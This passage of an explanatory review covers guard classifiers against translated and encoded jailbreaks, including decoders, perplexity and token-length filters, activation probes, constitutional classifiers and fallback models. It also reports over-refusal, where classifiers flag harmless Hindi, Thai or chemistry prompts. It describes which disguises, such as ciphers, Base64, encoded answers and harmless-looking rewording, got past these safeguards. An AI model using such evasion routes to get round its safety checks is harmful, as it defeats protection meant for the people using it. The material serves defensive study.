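An operator can also run both checks. Suppose, again for illustration, that translate-then-classify has the 82% recall and 3.6% false positive rate from the earlier example, and that a native guard has 75% and 3%. If their errors are independent, flagging a prompt when either check objects gives a recall of

1 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.955.

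| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate-then-classify alone | 82% | 3.6% |
| Native guard alone | 75% | 3.0% |
| Flag if either check objects | 95.5% | 6.5% |
| Flag only if both object | 61.5% | 0.1% |

In practice the errors will overlap, because both checks are less reliable on ambiguous requests and on languages with little training data. If the native guard caught only prompts that the translation check also caught, adding it would leave recall at 82%. The false positive rate under the "either" rule would still be between 3.6% and 6.6%, so the second check could add false alarms without improving recall.

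An operator can measure how much each check adds by running both on the same labelled prompts and counting the harmful ones that only one catches. This has to be done separately for each language, because a native guard might add a lot in Hindi, where it can recognize slang that the translator loses, and almost nothing in Somali. When the checks disagree, the service could also examine the prompt more closely instead of refusing it immediately, for example by passing it to a larger model.

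## Detecting and decoding disguised prompts

Translators and multilingual guards do little against a prompt written in Base64 or a cipher. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 82% of harmful prompts in plain English but less than 3% of those in Base64. An operator can decode a disguised prompt and classify the result, or flag any text that looks encoded without decoding it.

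### Decoding the prompt first

DecipherGuard adds a decoding step in front of Llama Guard 3. It covers three disguises: Base64, translation into Zulu, and the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

The algorithm first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it runs a language detector, and if the detector identifies Zulu, Google's translation service turns the prompt into English. The algorithm treats every other prompt as a possible Caesar cipher. It tries every possible letter shift, runs the language detector on each version and keeps the one that looks like English. Llama Guard then labels that version safe or unsafe.

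The harmless phrase "Water the plants" becomes "V2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==" in Base64, which the first step decodes directly. A Caesar shift of three turns the same phrase into "Zdwhu wkh sodqwv", and the algorithm has to search for the right shift to decode it.

| Letters moved back by | Result | English? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zdwhu wkh sodqwv | No |
| 1 | Ycvgt vjg rncpvu | No |
| 2 | Xbufs uif qmbout | No |
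| 3 | Water the plants | Yes |

Yang and colleagues describe choosing the most English-like version, but their pseudocode stops at the first version the detector labels English. With a short prompt, the detector could mislabel scrambled letters as English, which would end the search too early.

The pseudocode also has no branch for ordinary text in other languages. A Somali prompt is neither Base64 nor Zulu, so the algorithm shifts its letters as if it were a Caesar cipher, and Llama Guard could then check gibberish. An operator could avoid this by skipping the Caesar step whenever the detector confidently identifies the language of the original prompt.

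Yang and colleagues disguised 1,879 harmful prompts in ten ways. The decoder covers three of these disguises, and the table shows recall for those three. The other seven were mostly role-play templates and requests hidden in program code.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Decoding is only partly responsible for these gains, because DecipherGuard also fine-tunes Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts of the same ten kinds. Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They did not list false positive rates, but they did report a combined score,

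score = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)),

from which the rate follows. For the full system it is 1 − 0.9644²/0.9405, or about 1.1%.

| System | Recall, all ten disguises | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

Decoding alone raised recall by 18.6 percentage points, with no visible increase in false alarms. After fine-tuning, decoding added only 1.7 points. But every fine-tuning example was a jailbreak labeled unsafe, so the guard may have learned to flag any Base64 text, regardless of its content. All 2,000 harmless prompts in the test were plain instructions, so the test could not measure how often DecipherGuard would block harmless Base64 text, such as a student's exercise.

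### Flagging text that a model finds unlikely

Flagging avoids the need to know which code someone has used. An early method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

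Researchers developed these filters in 2023 against a different attack, in which a program searches for a string of odd characters that stops a model from refusing. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used the small model GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts containing such strings, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often short and contained non-English words, mathematics, code or misspellings. Combining perplexity with prompt length removed most of the false alarms, because the attack strings were long. Encoded prompts can be any length, so this correction may not work for them.

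In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured how often the filter flags ordinary users' prompts. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain harmful prompt in a public test set, so that the filter would react only to odd text. Averaged over five models, it still flagged 6% of normal instructions when it scored the whole prompt and 9% when it scored ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues considered dropping so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead.

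Perplexity filters also miss jailbreaks in fluent language. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one such filter flagged none of 3,000 fluently worded prompts, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Even for encoded text, these filters are less suitable than they seem. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) measured perplexity with three small models, and the scores for plain and encoded prompts overlapped too much for a clear separation. One likely reason is that some encodings are quite predictable. Binary text, for example, consists only of zeros, ones and spaces.

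### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan proposed a simpler filter that needs only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a large collection of text, so common English words end up as single tokens. Encoded text contains few familiar sequences, and the tokenizer has to build it from short pieces. The filter calculates

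characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

One example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the English text into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the English text and flags the shifted text.

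For a larger test, Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets, on subjects including a video game, science and ethical decisions. They encoded each prompt in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar shift of three, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. With the originals, this made about 120,000 prompts.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four encodings | Accuracy, all prompts |
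|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The filter's accuracy was identical for four very different encodings, which suggests that it caught nearly all of those encoded prompts and that its errors were plain prompts it wrongly flagged. Each comparison had equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, so an overall error of 0.4% for GPT-4o's tokenizer means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the plain prompts, or 8,000 per million.

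The filter worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan suggest sliding a five-token window along a prompt to find an encoded passage inside ordinary text. They give one example but no error rates. Checking every window creates many more chances for a false alarm than taking a single average over the whole prompt, since a web address or an unusual name could fill a window.

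These results measure how well the filter detects encoding, not harm. Most of the encoded prompts in the test were ordinary requests, and a service that refused everything the filter flagged would have refused nearly all of them.

### When a real language looks like a code

A tokenizer also splits text in a language into short pieces if its training text contained little of that language. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), almost all languages need between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as English to express the same content. So when a language needs several times as many tokens as English, each token must cover fewer characters on average, which is what the filter detects.

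Zychlinski and Kainan found that in Chinese and Arabic, the filter became much worse at telling ordinary text from encoded text. They did not report results for other languages, but tokenizer measurements give some idea of how the filter would perform. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens per word in professional translations of the same sentences, using the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share. Multiplying each count by the threshold of 2.92 gives the average word length, including spaces, that a language would need to pass the filter.

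| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Characters per word needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 3.6 |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.65 | 4.8 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 5.5 |
| Yoruba | Latin, with accents | 2.26 | 6.6 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 8.0 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | 8.27 | 24.2 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 26.2 |
| N'Ko | N'Ko | 10.87 | 31.7 |

Ordinary Amharic, Tigrinya and N'Ko text would certainly fail the filter. Each Ethiopic character stands for a syllable, so the average Amharic word is far shorter than 26 characters. Yoruba would probably fail often too, because most of its words are short. Zulu has long words and may fall close to the threshold. Given Dahir's token counts for Somali and the thresholds above for similar tokenizers, Somali words would need to average roughly six to seven characters to pass, so the filter might flag some ordinary Somali prompts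 too.

The problem depends heavily on the tokenizer. Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word on GPT-5's tokenizer but only 3.04 on Gemma 4's. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports median token counts relative to GPT-4o's of 0.90 for Gemma 3 and 1.62 for Llama 3 across 25 languages of India. An operator who changes models therefore has to measure each language again. A better tokenizer may reduce the problem without removing it, since even on Gemma 4's tokenizer, Amharic words would need to average about 8.5 characters to pass Gemma 3's threshold.

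Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run a second tokenizer, the one from GPT-2, which learned almost entirely from English text. It often breaks a single Chinese or Arabic character into several fragments of bytes. Decoded one at a time, these fragments become meaningless symbols, and together they are longer than the original text. The check is

ratio = total length of the separately decoded tokens / length of the text.

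The ratio is 1 for text in ordinary Latin letters, encoded or not, and greater than 1 for Chinese and Arabic. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting takes six GPT-2 tokens, each of which decodes to at least one symbol, so its ratio is at least 2. The filter can then leave Chinese and Arabic text alone instead of treating it as a code.

This should spare Amharic speakers, but it wouldn't help with Zulu or Somali, whose plain Latin letters also give a ratio of 1. The filter also no longer checks for codes in the exempted scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan left those codes aside for lack of evidence that attacks using them succeed. A separate threshold for each language would be more precise, but the operator would need samples of ordinary prompts in each one, including informal writing and mixed languages.

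### Harmless codes and unknown codes

Programmers paste Base64 while debugging, and students send Caesar ciphers from their homework. Decoding their prompts serves these users better than flagging the prompts for being encoded, because the classifier then evaluates the message itself. If the decoded text is "Water the plants", the service has no reason to refuse.

A decoder only recognizes the codes on its list. A program can try all 25 possible shifts of a Caesar cipher, but it cannot try every possible reassignment of the alphabet. DecipherGuard's decoder also treats the prompt as a whole, so it is poorly suited to a short encoded passage within an English request. Adding decoders covers more codes, but each one takes time and may turn a harmless string into misleading text.

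The two strategies work best together. A filter can pick out the small share of English prompts that look odd, and a decoder can try the common encodings on those. If the decoder produces readable text, a guard model can check it alongside the original. If not, the service could pass the prompt to a larger model or give only limited help. This follows Jain and colleagues' advice to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. None of these studies measured how the combination affects people who send encoded text for harmless reasons.

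### Reading the meaning from inside the model

If the protected model can read a code, its activations may contain the prompt's meaning, making a separate decoder unnecessary. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) built a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it in 53 natural languages and 20 encodings, including Base64, leetspeak and 14 Caesar shifts.

The probe needs a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar internal values. To find one, Verma and colleagues computed a score for each layer from N English sentences eᵢ and their translations lᵢ:

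U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − [1/(N(N − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ).

Here cos measures how closely the model's internal values for two sentences point in the same direction. The first term is the average similarity of true translations, and the second is the average for mismatched pairs. A high score means the layer responds more to a sentence's meaning than to its language. The score peaked at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages but stayed much lower for encodings, so the model's internal values for an encoded sentence did not closely resemble those for its English original.

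They then trained a small classifier on the values from layer 57. The training data was 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, converted into about half of the languages and encodings. Twelve of the encodings, including Base64 and leetspeak, did not appear in training. The table gives the average accuracy for OMNIGUARD and three separate guard models.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
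|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |

OMNIGUARD scored highest in low-resource languages, and on encoded prompts it scored far higher than Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard. AegisGuard Defensive, a guard from Nvidia, did even better on encoded prompts, but probably because it treats doubtful cases as unsafe, not because it could decode them. Another version that treats doubtful cases as safe scored only 44.2%.

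A detector can have high accuracy here and still raise many false alarms, because five of the seven test sets used for the encodings contain only harmful prompts. Across all 73 languages and encodings, OMNIGUARD averaged 88% on those five sets but 76% on the other two, which also contain harmless text. If it also caught 88% of the harmful items in the mixed sets, and half of the items were harmless, it flagged about 37% of the harmless ones. This estimate is rough because the mixed sets consist largely of online comments, not requests to a chatbot. An operator would still need to measure false alarms on harmless encoded prompts before using such a probe to refuse requests.

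A probe's accuracy also depends on how well the model can interpret the disguised prompt. Verma and colleagues found that OMNIGUARD was generally more accurate in languages and encodings in which Llama could distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. A version for images, built on the smaller model Molmo-7B, caught nearly all the harmful requests that appeared as rotated or mirrored text, but only 0.4% of those in Base64.

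A probe can fail on an unfamiliar format even when the words are readable. When harmful requests appeared inside computer code, a version of OMNIGUARD trained only on plain English was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Fewer than five examples of the new format brought its accuracy close to 100%. So a probe doesn't require a separate decoder for each disguise, but it may still need examples of a new disguise.

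A probe may also miss a disguised request if it reads the model's internal values too early. OMNIGUARD averages these values over the prompt's tokens, before the model has written anything. Some disguised requests rely on a rule that the model has to apply step by step, so the harmful meaning may take shape only as the model works out the answer. Frank's results suggest that, even within a single pass through the model, a probe can read a layer that is too early. An operator can train probes on several layers and keep running them while the model writes.

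## Building a classifier from written rules

Most guard models learn what counts as harmful from examples that earlier projects collected. To train a guard model called a constitutional classifier, the developer instead writes rules about forbidden and allowed content, called a constitution, and has a language model write examples based on them. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. The developer also chooses the languages and formats of the examples, so the method suits defending against translated and encoded jailbreaks.

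### From rules to a working classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their published constitution covers chemical weapons and has two lists. One forbids help with obtaining, making or delivering certain internationally controlled chemicals, and the other allows school chemistry, common medicines, cooking and many other subjects.

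A model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse writes prompts on the topics in both lists, then answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be mislabeled. The developers then vary the form of the examples and add ordinary harmless text from contractors. They fine-tune two classifiers on this data, one for prompts and one for answers.

The answer classifier has to work while the answer is still incomplete. For an answer of T tokens with a label y (1 if the whole answer is harmful, 0 if not), training minimizes

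L = λ L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), with k running from 1 to T.

Here pₖ is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by the constant λ. Late in training, the highest estimate so far in the answer replaces pₖ. This matches how the classifier is used, because the service stops the answer the first time an estimate passes the threshold.

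Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The system could flag at most 5% of the single messages in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Compared with no classifiers, it could flag at most 0.5 percentage points more of WildChat's longer conversations and 5 points more of the prompts in OR-Bench.

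Because of these limits, the list of allowed content also matters for catching harmful requests. A classifier that misclassifies school chemistry as weapons content needs a high threshold to stay within the limits, and a high threshold lets more harmful requests through. Including examples generated from the allowed list improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%.

### How translations and codes enter the training data

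Sharma and colleagues handled translations differently from codes. They varied both harmful and harmless examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and combining these methods. A translated example keeps its label because its meaning stays the same. They did not list the languages they used, and they withheld some details of the method for security.

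They also trained the prompt classifier to block, regardless of content, any attempt to set up coded communication or to obtain an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. They instructed it to flag every conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption. "A new language" seems to mean one the user invents, not an existing language such as Somali.

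Unlike a decoder, this rule does not need a list of known codes, but it would also block someone who explains a homemade cipher to the assistant as part of a children's game.

Another instruction, to flag any completely unintelligible conversation, could cause false positives for speakers of low-resource languages. A classifier that handles Somali poorly might flag an ordinary Somali conversation as unintelligible. Harmless Somali examples in the training data would reduce that risk, but it is unknown whether there were any.

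### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to try to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

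None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports combined. Participants tried encodings, but in the most successful reports they mainly reworded questions to look harmless or got the model to give very long answers.

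The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate made it unfit for public release, and much of its resistance to jailbreaks may have come from refusing so often.

The revised version used a smaller model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the classifiers, more training data and a much longer list of allowed content, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on synthetic jailbreaks made by combining known techniques with changes such as ciphers and translations. Of the 5,681 jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data, 14% were blocked without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. They reported one result for all the techniques together, so the result does not show how well the classifiers handled translated prompts.

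In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Refusals increased more for chemists than for users on average. The model itself refused 3.6% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

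Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons, from February 3 to 10, 2025. In its 2025 blog post on the research, the company reported about 3,700 hours of attempts and 339 participants who passed at least one question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

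Ciphers and encodings that got past the answer classifier were among the most successful jailbreak methods, so the rule against coded communication had not stopped these attacks. The classifier evaluates the answer without the prompt, and an encoded answer can be hard to judge on its own.

The challenge made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a real service could patch them. Even so, the result shows the limits of the 95% figure, which was measured on a fixed set of synthetic jailbreaks and not against people who adapt when an attempt fails.

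### Why the harmless examples need translating too

A developer who wants to stop translated jailbreaks might translate only the harmful examples. The classifier can then learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. Suppose the training data has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in English, and the developer adds 500 harmful prompts in Chinese. Every Chinese prompt in the data is harmful, so a classifier that flags all Chinese text makes no mistakes on the Chinese training prompts.

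The evidence that the language alone provides is

log[P(Chinese | harmful) / P(Chinese | harmless)].

In this example, a third of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones are in Chinese, so the ratio of the two shares is infinite. If the developer also adds 500 harmless Chinese prompts, Chinese makes up a third of both groups. The ratio becomes 1 and its logarithm 0, so the classifier has to rely on what the prompt asks for.

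This happened with an early version of the guard HaloGuard, described in Astroware AI's technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). That version's training data included translations of harmful examples only, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly dangerous.

### How HaloGuard balances its examples

Astroware released HaloGuard's weights in July 2026 in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both check only prompts. The constitution has 29 sets of rules for harmful subjects, from weapons to fraud and harassment, and 17 for ordinary harmless ones. Astroware divided these into 2,940 narrow topics and generated about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages.

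Like MSafeTemp, HaloGuard pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, but its harmless prompts keep the subject and much of the vocabulary and change the purpose. Each takes one of nine angles, such as law, history or detection. For example, a request for a message that tricks bank customers might be paired with "How have courts punished people who persuaded bank customers to send them their passwords?"

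Astroware translates both harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, and disguises both with Base64, look-alike characters and other methods. HaloGuard should therefore learn that Base64 alone is not evidence of harm, whereas Sharma and colleagues taught their classifier to treat coded communication as a reason to block. Astroware's approach is less likely to block harmless encoded text from programmers and students, but it requires the classifier to understand that text. Yet Astroware says it aims only to make common disguises familiar to the model, not to teach it to decode them.

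Translating harmful prompts can also introduce labelling errors. One translation model refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English refusal phrases missed the refusal, which entered the data with a harmless label. Astroware now turns each translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with 16 standard refusals. It discards translations with a similarity above 0.72. In its checks, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61.

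Another model checks that each translated harmful prompt is still harmful. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so Astroware switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. If a translation in one of these languages turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the remaining checks may not catch it.

### HaloGuard's error rates

All the figures here come from the developer. Averaged over seven mostly English tests, the smaller model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best of the other guards tested. The report gives the larger model's error rates as 3.5% and 9.6% in one place and as 4.7% and 7.7% in another.

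Astroware reviewed many of the errors against its own rules and concluded that 77% of the apparently missed harmful prompts were mislabeled harmless prompts. Correcting those labels would lower the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. But Astroware, the developer, decided which labels were wrong, so the correction needs an outside check.

The error rates by language group are much less even.

| Language group | 0.8B: harmless flagged (%) | 0.8B: harmful missed (%) | 4B: harmless flagged (%) | 4B: harmful missed (%) |
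|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |

The smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts here, about the same share as in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and more than in the European group. Only the last two groups had much higher rates, at about two-thirds of harmless prompts. The report concludes that HaloGuard flags too much in every non-English group by comparing these rates with the 4.3% from the English tests, but the English row gives a fairer comparison.

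Those two rows probably represent one language each. PolyGuard's test set has 17 languages: English, Arabic, Hindi, Thai, three from East Asia and ten from Europe. Weighting the smaller model's false positive rates by those numbers gives

(22.1 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7 + 3 × 22.5 + 10 × 16.2) / 17 = 23.9,

which is exactly the overall average that Astroware reports. The same weights also reproduce the larger model's average of 19.2. The Indic row is therefore most likely Hindi alone, and the Southeast Asian row Thai alone, although the report describes this test and PolyGuard's as separate. CREST had similar trouble with Thai.

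Harmful prompts make up a larger share of the training examples in the Indic (28.7%) and Southeast Asian (30.1%) groups than in the East Asian (25.4%) and European (26.7%) groups, where HaloGuard raises far fewer false alarms. These figures do not support Astroware's explanation that the false alarms come from a shortage of harmful examples. Poor translations or the base model's weaker ability in Hindi and Thai might explain them better. Balancing the labels removes one misleading cue, but it would not fix either of these problems.

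The training data also includes Somali, Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, but the results have no row for African languages. Astroware also left out prompts that mix languages and acknowledges that HaloGuard covers them only partly.

### Revising the rules in service

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how a company can revise such rules after launch. Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives two reasons for widening them: well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with dangerous research, and the model had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Answering a flagged request with a weaker model instead of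 refusing it is called a fallback. At launch, fallbacks of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

The biology rules caught very simple questions. The day after launch, "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

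The 85% figure is the drop in how often the classifier intervenes, and a looser classifier would also intervene less. To show that the new classifier better separates harmful from harmless requests, Anthropic would have to report how many harmful requests each version missed. It says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests, but it gives no miss rate. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes the reduction more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

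The same announcement reports that the cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

Retraining can also increase false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards soon after launch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

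### The safety margin and what fallback changes

Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

The margin helps against disguises that weaken the warning signs without removing them. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 in English and 0.5 in a language the classifier handles less well. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 would stop the translated request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. A jailbreak may also succeed only within the margin, unlocking something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic placed the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

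Fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify because it lowers the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs F, a missed harmful request costs M and p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M).

If refusing a harmless request outright does 1 unit of harm and answering a harmful one does 99, the operator should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If blocked requests go to a weaker model instead, and a mistaken block does only 0.25 units of harm because the user still gets a decent answer, the threshold drops to about 0.25%. This assumes that the weaker model can't give the same dangerous help.

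When a request falls back to another model, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1. Biology requests now fall back to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

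The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

Anthropic charges for the weaker model's fallback reply, and also charges for the blocked request if the biology classifier stops it before any answer begins.

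### What narrow coverage leaves out

Anthropic's classifiers are limited to a few subjects. Those for Fable 5 cover offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on building advanced language models. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers were even narrower. Their constitution lists fake identity documents and phishing scams as things they should not flag, because those are harmful but unrelated to chemistry. A request in Somali for a message that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords would count as harmless under those rules.

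The narrow focus suits the threat that Sharma and colleagues had in mind, a non-expert who needs correct help at every step of a long process. In a simple model, they assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model's help. With the classifiers, they assumed a 60% chance of equally good help and a 40% chance of partial help, which succeeds half the time. The success rate per step is then

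0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. The paper's simulation put the reduction closer to 100,000. The paper stresses that this is an illustration, since real steps are not independent and people can recover from mistakes.

The calculation does not apply to most of the harms in multilingual tests. Fraud or harassment may take only one message, so a classifier that blocks 95% of attempts still lets one in 20 succeed completely. These harms are also more common and harder to distinguish from ordinary conversation, so a wide safety margin would affect many more users.

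A constitution can cover subjects such as fraud and harassment, as HaloGuard's does, but HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai show that a broad classifier can block many harmless requests. If only narrow classifiers are in place, a Somali speaker's protection against fraud or harassment still depends on the model's safety training and on any general guard that works in Somali.

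## Checking the answer together with the prompt

An answer check can catch a disguised request that the prompt check missed. To comply, the model has to work out what the request means, and its answer may reveal that meaning.

*Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded jailbreaks against models that read images as well as text, reports that encoded prompts often lead the model to restate the request without answering it. If the restatement is in plain words, a classifier can read the request there, but restatements can also distort test results. An automatic judge may count a restated harmful request as a harmful answer, which inflates the attack success rate, or a restated harmless question as a helpful answer, which understates over-refusal.

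A disguised answer reveals much less, and disguising it was among the most successful methods in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge.

### What a classifier needs to read a disguised answer

A guard that lets harmful encoded text through may have been unable to read it, or may have picked up the harmful content and still labelled it safe. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to distinguish these failures in two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a probe on each guard's activations for plain English prompts, then applied it to the same prompts disguised in 19 ways. If the probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, the guard had probably recovered some of the meaning.

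An ordinary significance test suggested that this worked for 17 disguises in one guard and 12 in the other. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and the probe could use that difference to tell them apart. Correcting for length left six disguises for one guard and seven for the other, and a comparison with codes that the guards' underlying models could not decode left four for each. Only one disguise, ordinary text with invisible characters mixed in, still showed the same failure in both guards after a final check on prompts that were new to the probe. One guard let through 8 of 100 harmful prompts whose content the probe could detect, and the other let through 7. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 prompts written in true ciphers, and the probe could not show whether the guards had decoded any of them.

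More safety training can help a guard that reads the harmful content but does not act on it. A guard that cannot read the text needs a decoder, a more capable underlying model or some other way to get its meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts, but the same reasoning applies to answers.

| Form of the answer | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|
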